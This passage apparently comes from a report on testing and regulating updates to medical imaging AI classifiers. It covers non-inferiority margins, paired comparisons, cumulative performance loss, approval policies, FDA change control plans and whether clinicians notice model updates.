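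Researchers can also combine methods for reducing bias with methods for reducing forgetting. In the six-round test, EWC alone reached 24.4% accuracy on the darkest skin and 32.4% overall. When Bayasi and colleagues added either of two standard bias-reduction techniques, accuracy rose to 38.5% or 39.8% on the darkest skin and by about two points overall. Despite the overall gain, both techniques lowered accuracy on skin type III by two or three points, and one also lowered it slightly on types I, IV and V.

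## Accepting or rejecting a corrected version

Published results can't tell a maker what its own correction has cost, so it has to test each corrected version before release and keep the old one in use unless the new one passes. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out a release procedure on this principle. Adapted to a diagnostic classifier, it runs as follows:

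1. Before testing, the maker writes down the largest loss it will accept for each dangerous diagnosis and for the model overall.
2. Developers pick one candidate using the retention set, then freeze it.
3. They run the old and new versions on the same final test images and keep each image's two results together.
4. Clinicians review every negative flip in a dangerous diagnosis.
5. If the new version breaches any margin, the maker rejects it. Another attempt needs new test cases.

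Clinicians' review is an addition to the published procedure. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average score for a group of cases can hold steady even when the classifier gets some cases wrong that it previously got right, so the margins alone would not reveal these new errors.

### Ruling out a loss

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the two versions are equally good, and the maker looks for evidence against it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by more than the margin, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, and the maker needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. With too few cases, an ordinary test tends to miss a real loss, whereas a non-inferiority test tends to reject the new version.

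Zhang and colleagues calculate how often two release rules would let through a worse version. Suppose a new version is 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points. A maker who releases the version unless the loss is significantly larger than the margin will release it 56% of the time, while one who requires evidence that the loss is within the margin will release it less than 0.1% of the time.

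They also simulated updates tested on 32 groups of 512 cases each, where one group's loss slightly exceeded the margin. Releasing an update unless it showed statistically significant harm let the bad update through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. With a single group, the first rule let it through in 92.7% of trials. This rate rose with the number of groups because the rule required stronger evidence of harm in each one, to limit false alarms. Non-inferiority tests need no such adjustment when the new version has to pass all of them, so adding diagnoses doesn't increase the risk of releasing a bad version, though it does make a good version more likely to fail.

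The size of the margin is a clinical decision. Kelly and colleagues used a 5% margin for both sensitivity and specificity when they compared Google's mammography system with human readers. For a classifier that catches 90% of melanomas, a five-point loss of sensitivity would raise the share missed from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase. A margin on overall accuracy gives little protection to a rare diagnosis, as the earlier example of 1,000 skin images showed.

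### How many cases a decision takes

The usual approximate 95% interval for a measured sensitivity p, from n diseased cases, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At a sensitivity of 90%, the interval is about plus or minus 8 points with 50 cases, 4 points with 200, and 2 points with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases.

A corrected version can show no negative flips on 100 melanomas and still have a true flip rate near 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with about 95% confidence takes about 300 melanomas without a flip.

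Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the maker of the skin classifier tests them on 200 melanomas from the older dermatoscopes:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 174 | 6 | 180 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the eight melanomas on which the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of the eight would be equally likely to favor either one. A split of six to two or more uneven would then occur 29% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

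That doesn't make the new version safe to release. Its measured sensitivity is 2 points lower, with a standard error of:

√(6 + 2 − (6 − 2)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 1.4 points

Allowing for chance, the true loss could be as large as 4.3 points (2 + 1.645 × 1.4, the one-sided 95% limit), so the version passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. If the maker had tested each version on a different set of 200 melanomas, the standard error would have been 3.1 points and the limit 7.1, so the version would have failed at either margin.

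The maker can use the same arithmetic to work out in advance how many melanomas the test needs. If two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 4% of melanomas, the maker needs about 275 melanomas for an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin, or about 620 with a 2-point margin.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Confirming hundreds of diagnoses is expensive, and most of the labels don't help compare the two versions. Balachandran (2026) notes in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that a case on which both versions give the same answer can't change the difference in accuracy, whatever the true diagnosis. The maker can therefore run both versions on unlabelled images and ask experts to label only the images on which the versions disagree.

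*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) describes work at the device maker Medtronic on a program that checks heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those, 93% fewer than the full set. The new version's estimated specificity was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% it scored on a separate, fully labelled set from other patients.

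However, calculating the new version's specificity from the disagreements meant assuming that the old version still had the 72.7% specificity measured in an earlier study. In the fully labelled set, the old version's specificity was 81.4%, and the improvement was 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 points estimated from the disagreements. Differences between the patients may explain this, but an old performance figure is an unreliable baseline if patients or equipment have changed since.

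Balachandran also accepts some updates without labels. If two versions disagree on a smaller share of cases than the margin, accuracy can't have fallen by more than the margin. This limit holds for overall accuracy, but sensitivity to a rare disease can fall much further. If melanomas make up 5% of images and the versions disagree on 1% of images, all of those disagreements could be melanomas that only the old version caught, and sensitivity would have dropped by 20 points.

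### Reviewing the flips

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography program, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

| Cancers | Scored 10 by both | Newer version only | Older version only | Neither |
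|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 |
| Found between screenings (200) | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 |

For cancers found at screening, the newer version was clearly better. By McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 58 to 11 would occur by chance less than once in a million times. For cancers found between screenings, the number scored 10 barely changed, from 90 to 89, even though almost a quarter of them moved into or out of that top category.

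The cancers that lost a top score at screening also differed in grade from those that gained one. Six of the 10 invasive cancers that lost it were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, compared with nine of the 45 graded invasive cancers that gained it. With so few losses, this difference may be chance, and some of the cancers that lost the top score still scored 8 or 9. But a pathologist or radiologist would not weight all cancers equally, as a count of flips does.

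*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes a workable review method, used to assess software that detects blood clots in the lungs. When the software and the original radiology report disagreed, a chest radiologist and another doctor each reviewed the case independently, and a third specialist settled any differences. These reviewers could see the software's output. When deciding whether to release an update, it would be better to hide from reviewers which version gave which answer, so that those who favour the update can't excuse its mistakes.

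The review will also reveal wrong labels and cases that experts can't agree on. The maker should decide beforehand which flips are serious enough to block a release. Blocking a release over a single flip would stop nearly every update, because even two networks trained in the same way disagree on some images.

### Small losses that add up

A model can lose a lot of sensitivity over a series of updates even if each update passes its test. Suppose each new version is allowed to lose up to 3 percentage points of sensitivity compared with the one before, and each loses 2. With enough test cases, every update will usually pass, but after five updates sensitivity will have fallen from 90% to 80%. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from non-inferiority trials that compare each new drug with the last.

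In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six policies for approving updates. Four of them test whether each proposed version is acceptable, meaning that neither sensitivity nor specificity is more than 5 points worse and at least one is better. The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, proposed versions slowly got worse. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, they improved as training data accumulated.

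| Policy | Rule for approval | Declining: final | Up and down: final | Improving: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Approve everything | Near guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version, with a cap on bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
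| BABR | As BAC, with a higher cap after proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Fixed | Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |

In the declining simulation, each proposed update made either sensitivity or specificity 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Reset accepted about nine of these updates. Each looked like a fair trade-off compared with the version before it, but sensitivity and specificity both ended about 7 points lower.

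Baseline worked well in that case but badly when the performance of proposed versions went up and down. The first version had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so later versions could lose much of the model's gains and still compare well with the first. A maker should therefore compare each new version with both the first authorised version and the most recent one. BAC and BABR also compare it with every version approved in between.

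These two policies also account for unacceptable versions that pass a test by chance, and this happens more often as a maker runs more tests. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each test uses up part of this allowance, and the maker gets that part back once the test drops out of the window. BABR adds to the allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

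Stricter policies delayed good updates. In the improving simulation, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but patients spent longer with worse versions under the stricter ones. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 1.5 points lower under BAC than under Reset, and nearly 10 points lower than under blind approval. Most of that delay came from testing at all, rather than from the extra error control. Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. To combine lasting error control with fast approval of good updates, they tentatively suggest having experts analyse the model thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

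### When patients change between updates

The 2019 guarantees assume a stable population. When Feng and colleagues simulated a population in which the better version kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model, because versions that had performed better in testing performed worse by the time they were used on patients.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addressed this by running several approval policies side by side, from cautious to permissive, and giving more weight to those whose approved models have recently made fewer errors. One policy always declines to make a prediction and incurs a fixed loss for doing so, which limits the average loss when all the models are doing badly. In a clinic, declining would mean passing the case to a doctor.

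No fixed policy was best in all four of Feng's simulations. Repeated significance tests worked well when the population was stable but poorly when it shifted after each approval. The combined method, which chose among 12 policies, matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies in every simulation. On ten years of intensive-care records, the original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The combined method kept the average loss near 0.08 by approving retrained models, though blind approval did slightly better, at 0.075.

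This guarantee is not enough protection for a rare cancer, because it covers the average loss over time and across all patients. It also assumes that the population changes only gradually, and the method needs a fresh random sample of labelled patients at every step.

Later work limits the risk over a model's lifetime. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets a limit in advance on the chance of ever deploying a version whose error rate is too high, and the limit holds however many updates follow. It tests AI programs that analyse experiments, so it can simulate new test data for each update. An imaging company has to find new patients. Balachandran also spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of updates, and lets the maker check the results continuously without invalidating the test.

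A simple way to divide such a budget is to give each update half of what remains. With a 5% budget, the first update gets a 2.5% chance of a wrong approval, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The test becomes stricter each time, and by the tenth update it needs nearly three times as many cases as the first. An error budget limits wrong approvals but not the losses that the margins allow. Zhang and colleagues note that these losses add up separately, so a maker still needs a fixed reference version or a limit on the total loss.

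### Many attempts on one test set

A maker who tests many versions on the same images will eventually find one that passes by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed a test at the ordinary 5% significance level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the 5% among the 100 candidates, the rate of harmful releases fell to 3.0%.

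Choosing the best of many versions causes the same problem even when nobody intends to exploit the test. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates to models that predict from tabular data, including clinical data. When a developer picked the best-scoring change and accepted it for any gain on the same validation data, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates, depending on the collection, brought no improvement on data held out from the start. Of the updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than two points.

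McNemar's test doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the maker chose the two versions before seeing the results. Sunaryono's remedy is to choose an update on two thirds of the data, judge it on the remaining third, and repeat until each third has been used for judging. The maker accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. This cut false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. But the test covers one overall score, so each dangerous diagnosis would still need its own margin.

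Even a pass or fail result reveals information about the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who made 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible, and who learned only whether each change had passed on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. With no correction for repeated testing, there was a 75% chance that at least one inferior version would pass. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

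The 2022 paper keeps the answers to pass or fail and adds an error budget. The simplest method divides this budget equally among every test that could follow from any series of answers. With 15 updates there are 32,767 such tests, so hardly anything passes. Better methods carry the unused budget forward after each approval and account for the close similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average and ended with an AUC of 0.75, while the best method approved 5.5 and ended with 0.80.

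Fresh cases are the safest remedy, if the maker can get them. Burgon and colleagues warn that changing the test data weakens comparisons between versions, but a maker who has kept the first and most recent authorised versions can run both on the new images alongside the candidate. If fresh cases are scarce, the maker can save them for the final decision, limit the number of attempts in advance, and have someone outside the project report only whether each attempt passes or fails.

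### The cost of saying no

A strict test can also harm patients by keeping a known error in use. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test cases per digit and a margin of 3 points. It rejected every candidate, even in an experiment where further training had improved average accuracy. Their statistical test makes few assumptions and needs a lot of data. With 36 cases and the test's error rate set at 5%, a new version would have to score about 38 points higher than the old one to pass, which is impossible if the old one is 95% accurate.

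The skin classifier's maker has a milder form of this problem. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one, but disagrees with it on 4% of melanomas, has about a 68% chance of passing a test with 200 melanomas from the older dermatoscopes and a 3-point margin. If it also has to pass the same test for squamous cell carcinoma, its chance of passing both is slightly less than half. Meanwhile, the old version misses about 15 melanomas a month at the clinics with the new dermatoscope. Collecting enough squamous cell carcinomas at those clinics for the final test takes 13 months, during which the old version misses nearly 200 melanomas there.

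The right margin also depends on how many patients each group contains. If the correction raises sensitivity to melanoma on the new dermatoscope from 57% to 87%, it finds about 10 more of the 35 melanomas photographed there each month. A 3-point loss on the older dermatoscopes would cancel this out if those clinics saw 350 melanomas a month. If they saw 100 a month, the correction would find about three more melanomas for every one it newly missed, but the old version would have found the missed ones. The maker has to weigh this before the test, because a margin relaxed to fit the results would not limit the loss in sensitivity.

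Showing a large gain takes far fewer cases than ruling out a small loss. In a test on 50 melanomas imaged with the new dermatoscope, the corrected version might detect 16 that the old version missed and miss one that the old version detected. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The clinics can supply images of 50 melanomas in six weeks. The maker could then release the correction only for images labelled with the new dermatoscope's name, and keep the old version for all others until the larger test is complete. Dermatologists would still read the new device's images during that time, because a test on melanomas alone does not measure whether the model has become worse at detecting squamous cell carcinoma.

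## What regulators require of an update

A corrected classifier that passes its manufacturer's tests may still need a regulator's permission before hospitals can use it. In the United States, most diagnostic imaging software reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The manufacturer records smaller changes in its own quality system.

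Whether an update needs a new submission depends on its effect, not on how many weights the maker altered. Editing a single layer or changing the threshold can require one if it changes which melanomas the model flags.

### Why most models stay locked

AI devices on the US market generally stay locked until the maker releases a new version. Wu and colleagues examined 567 FDA authorisations for 416 AI devices up to July 2023 to see how often makers do this. Makers reported at least one update for 101 of the devices, but reported retraining on new data for only six. The most common update, reported for 55 devices, was a new prediction task. Makers gave little detail about the retraining. For one device they reported 400 scans, for another 30% more data, and for three they gave no amount.

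The true number of retrained devices is probably higher. The makers of about 20 other devices reported better algorithms without explaining what had changed, and FDA authorisations don't include retraining that a maker considered too minor for a submission.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low number to cost as well as regulation. A maker has to obtain new images, pay experts to label them, and prepare a submission that takes most of the work the first one did. New features bring in more customers than retraining does. A company with few customers may not afford regular updates.

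### Permission in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes to a device, when it submits the device to the FDA. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan include the same three parts as in the 2024 edition: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission.

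In the 2024 edition, the FDA divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker of the skin classifier could submit a plan like this one with its first correction, to cover later ones:

| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on images from new dermatoscopes that meet a stated image standard, at most twice a year, and send the same version to every clinic |
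| Protocol: data | Confirm every cancer by biopsy, and keep test patients separate from training patients |
| Protocol: retraining | Start from the old weights, rehearse on at least 800 anchor images, then average with the old version |
| Protocol: performance | Show higher melanoma sensitivity on the new device, and rule out a loss of more than 3 points for either cancer on older devices |
| Protocol: updates | Send clinics the new sensitivity for each cancer and device, and keep the old version ready to restore |
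| Impact assessment | Retraining could cause missed carcinomas or false alarms on older devices; separate tests for each cancer and for benign lesions reduce this risk |

The impact assessment should compare the device with and without each change, and discuss how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before retraining the model, when it can't reliably predict which diagnosis the model will get worse at, so only the performance tests can show a loss.

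### What a plan can and can't cover

The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kinds of patients and images, adding support for new makes of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup. The device must generally keep its original intended use.

One of the FDA's six hypothetical examples is software that analyses skin lesions. Its plan covers phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum standard, so the maker can add two new phones after showing that performance is equivalent. Adding a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves would need a new submission. In another example, software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays can't start detecting pneumothorax under its existing plan.

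A maker therefore can't get advance permission to fix whatever errors turn up. A plan could cover a new dermatoscope because the maker knows clinics will buy new equipment. The maker would find it harder to plan for a classifier relying on an irrelevant feature that nobody suspected, such as an ink mark, though a plan for ordinary retraining on new data might cover this.

The maker also has to follow the methods in the plan. The FDA gives the example of a company that retrained its ventilator software as planned but had to use a different reference standard to judge the results, and so needed a new submission. The skin classifier's maker would probably also need a new submission if rehearsal failed and it switched to X-Edit, or if it replaced biopsies with the opinions of a panel of dermatologists.

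If a maker does not or cannot follow its plan for changing a device, the FDA calls this a deviation. A device changed in a way that deviates from the plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the agency can seek to seize it or stop its sale. A maker can still choose not to make a planned change, or file an ordinary submission for it instead.

If a new version fails its tests, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The maker can test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, a batch of images was corrupt, but each retest gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, so a maker can't simply relax a margin after a disappointing result.

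### Whether a maker has to test for lost diagnoses

The FDA guidance covers catastrophic forgetting in general terms, without naming it. The FDA recommends testing the specifications a change is meant to improve and any others it might affect. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version, which helps catch small losses that add up over several updates.

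In an appendix, the FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider. These include how they will check that better sensitivity hasn't caused an unacceptable loss of specificity, which high-risk groups need separate tests, and how they will make sure the rest of the software still works if they retrain only part of it. The FDA notes that some questions won't apply to every device.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published similar principles in August 2026 in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, also known as N90. Under N90, changed software should keep meeting the performance requirements of the version that regulators authorised earlier, including requirements the change wasn't meant to affect. Where applicable, makers can test changes both individually and together, since a loss may be too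 large only when the changes are combined.

N90 comes close to requiring a test for forgetting, but it is not a regulation, and a manufacturer could follow it and still release a correction that makes the model worse at detecting a disease. One reason is that a performance requirement can be lower than the model's actual performance. If the requirement is 80% sensitivity and the model achieves 90%, a correction that lowers sensitivity to 82% still meets the requirement, even though the model now misses 18% of cancers instead of 10%.

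A requirement can also combine several diagnoses. Suppose the skin classifier only has to maintain its sensitivity to cancer as a whole:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 255 of 300 (85%) | 276 of 300 (92%) |
| Squamous cell carcinomas found | 90 of 100 (90%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| All cancers found | 345 of 400 (86%) | 348 of 400 (87%) |

The new version passes even though it misses 18 more carcinomas. To prevent this, the maker has to write a separate requirement for each dangerous diagnosis, and preferably for each type of device. The IMDRF wants acceptance criteria to be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful, but it leaves the maker to propose the diagnoses, the margins and the number of test cases.

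The FDA also asks how makers will add to or replace older test data so that performance reflects current patients, and whether they will remove obsolete data. If the skin classifier's maker removed the test images taken with the older dermatoscopes, it could no longer detect a loss of performance at the clinics that still use them.

The FDA's examples only partly test for lost performance. In one, a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms and has to show that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In the feeding-tube example, retraining raises sensitivity, but the summary doesn't mention specificity. Real plans need far more detail than these summaries, but none of the six examples includes a test of whether a change aimed at one diagnosis worsens performance on another.

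A binding US rule addresses the risk more directly, although it covers software that takes measurements from medical images, not software that diagnoses disease. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an order in the Federal Register, lists the risks of carrying out a change plan, including inaccurate output on specifications that the device met when the FDA cleared it. Makers must document how they will test planned changes and reduce the risks, but the rule doesn't prescribe a specific test for lost performance.

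US law also provides a partly fixed reference point. If a company bases a 510(k) submission on an earlier device with a change plan, it must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. However, once the FDA clears a modified version in a later submission, companies can use that version for comparison, so small losses can still build up across submissions.

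### What users have to be told

The FDA recommends stating in the labelling that the device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not describe planned changes that users don't have yet. By law, the FDA can also require a plan to include notices to users if the device doesn't work as intended. The measurement software in the 2026 order must have a version history and a description of how users will learn of changes.

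A statement of current performance may not show users what an update has made worse. A dermatologist would have to find the previous figures and compare them, and overall sensitivity would not reveal the missed carcinomas in the example above. The FDA does recommend telling users about differences in performance, and the appendix to its guidance raises the possibility of running earlier patients' images through the new version. This could reveal negative flips in patients the clinic already knows. Makers would then consider how to tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

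The IMDRF suggests that a release note may be enough for an update with little effect on daily work, but that users may need advance warning of a major change. The new version of Lunit's chest X-ray software would have justified advance warning, because using it with the old threshold sent hundreds more people for laboratory tests.

Device makers mostly rely on documents to tell users about updates. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study of change plans by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, in which 70% of devices with a plan for notifying users used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used notices in the software itself, and 30% used direct correspondence. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update announced only there.

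### Europe and the United Kingdom

A change plan accepted in the US doesn't permit a maker to update its software in other countries. The IMDRF warns that some jurisdictions may not accept change plans, and that those that do may disagree about which changes need authorisation.

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Manufacturers have to inform the notified body of substantial changes. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance.

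The EU's AI Act is closer to the US system. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices, so makers still have to follow the device rules.

In 2023, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and its US and Canadian counterparts published guiding principles for change plans. These principles don't authorise any particular update, so a maker still has to follow the UK's device rules. A company that sells in all three markets may have to run a corrected version in one and the old version in another, and monitor both.

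### Slow fixes and unsafe ones

Few makers have used change plans so far. Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They called this a possible missed opportunity to improve performance and said the barriers had not yet been identified. Their count may be slightly low, because the earliest plan they found dates from the third quarter of 2023, while the Federal Register order shows the FDA had already classified heart ultrasound software with a plan in February 2023.

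Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The devices' public summaries did not state how much performance would have to drift before the maker retrained the model, so hospitals can't use them to judge when to expect a correction.

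Critics argue that the rules keep known errors in use. Wu and colleagues point out that an unchanging model can also endanger patients, and cite a widely used sepsis model that performed much worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. They doubt that change plans will help much, because makers still have to do most of the expensive testing and documentation.

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to let companies that already had clearance for one product of this kind market certain others without a 510(k) submission. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), these companies would have had to monitor performance after release and supply their products only to sites that trained their users.

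The FDA refused the exemption on April 1, 2026. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that clearance for one device doesn't show that a company can develop the next one properly. It also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice changes that affect safety. A doctor reading a mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and may not learn the right answer until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. This argument applies strongly to forgetting, because a radiologist who trusts the software has no reason to suspect that it has stopped detecting a disease.

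Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or results. The agency took this as evidence that its review is necessary. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company Harrison.ai argues that the holds show the standards of evidence need re-examining, and that change plans don't solve this problem. The hold rate alone can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show how many of those products would have harmed patients.

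Less FDA review would also leave more work for hospitals. Members of the American College of Radiology worried that hospitals would have to check the software themselves without being paid for it, and that small practices lacked the means to do so. The FDA may clarify what it expects of manufacturers in its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, which it issued as a draft in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

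The pneumothorax experiment shows why some outside review is useful. A company that tested the retrained models only at the new hospital could have released any of them in good faith. A regulator can catch the problem only by asking for results from both hospitals.

Much of the delay for a rare disease would remain even without a regulator. With a change plan, the skin classifier's maker would not need a new submission for each later correction, but would still have to wait a long time for enough squamous cell carcinomas to test each one. Regulators could shorten that wait by letting the maker release a correction for the new dermatoscope first.

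## How a lost diagnosis reaches patients, and how to catch it after release

A corrected model can pass its tests and get a regulator's permission even though it can no longer detect a condition it used to detect, most likely a rare one with few test cases. The harm depends on how the hospital uses the model's output and how soon somebody notices the loss.

### Where the missed case goes

In triage, the model sorts the queue of images, and a patient whose disease it no longer detects waits behind less urgent cases. A radiologist still reads the image eventually, so the harm comes from the delay. A few hours' delay can be fatal for a patient with a brain bleed but matters little for one with a slow-growing tumour.

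Some programmes also use the score to decide how many people read an image. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, two radiologists read each mammogram that the Transpara software scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. A cancer whose score drops from 10 to 9 after an update would lose its second reader. In the Norwegian comparison by Larsen and colleagues, 24 of the cancers that surfaced between screenings lost their top score in this way. Two radiologists had originally read 20 of those 24 mammograms as normal, so the old version's score would have been the only warning. (About as many cancers gained a top score, and the comparison used stored images, so it changed nobody's care.)

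When the software acts as a second reader, a lost diagnosis falsely reassures the radiologist. A radiologist who hesitates over a faint shadow sees that the software hasn't marked it and moves on. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a Moscow programme designed to replace one of two radiologists with software, which leaves one person to catch whatever the software misses.

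In autonomous screening, no human reads the X-ray. The World Health Organization recommends three programs that can read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in place of a human, mainly for places with too few radiologists. A person who scores below the threshold goes home without a laboratory test. Some of those with tuberculosis would come back because of symptoms, but 133 of the 280 people with a positive tuberculosis test in Codlin and colleagues' Vietnamese test set had no cough, fever, weight loss or night sweats.

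### Why clinicians are unlikely to notice

People who work with a program for months learn where they can trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a program predicts hospital readmission well for elderly patients. The developer then releases a new version that raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its errors on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts the program.

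They tested the effect with a game. Online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while working out the answer independently earned nothing. Always accepting earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects the program got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85%. If the new errors were a subset of the old ones (only small blue squares, for example), the workers earned more. If the update introduced errors on other kinds of object, they did worse than workers whose program stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

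The workers learned after every round whether they had been right. A radiologist may wait months to find out, or never find out, so relearning should take longer in a clinic. On the other hand, the workers had no skill of their own to fall back on, because the game's correct answers were random.

Users may not notice when a model changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using face recognition software. Each person did eight searches, and the software switched at random between a 2017 model and a much better one from 2021. After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous one. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed and 62% of those where it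 hadn't.

The participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task, and a radiologist who had used one program for a year would probably do better. But the participants had advantages a radiologist would not. They knew a change was possible, were looking for one, and could see the number of results from both searches side by side. The change was also large, since the old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one 20, whereas a classifier that has forgotten one diagnosis looks the same as before on every other image.

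*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update lowered its performance. It also cites other work in which a simple notice of the update helped repair trust after failures.

### Updates that users can't see into

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when an expert can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output for the same input than the previous version did. Suppose a doctor sees two patients with the same findings, one before an update and one after, and the program gives them different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be better or may be a new error, and the doctor has no way to find out which. Hatherley expects some users to defer to the new version simply because it is new.

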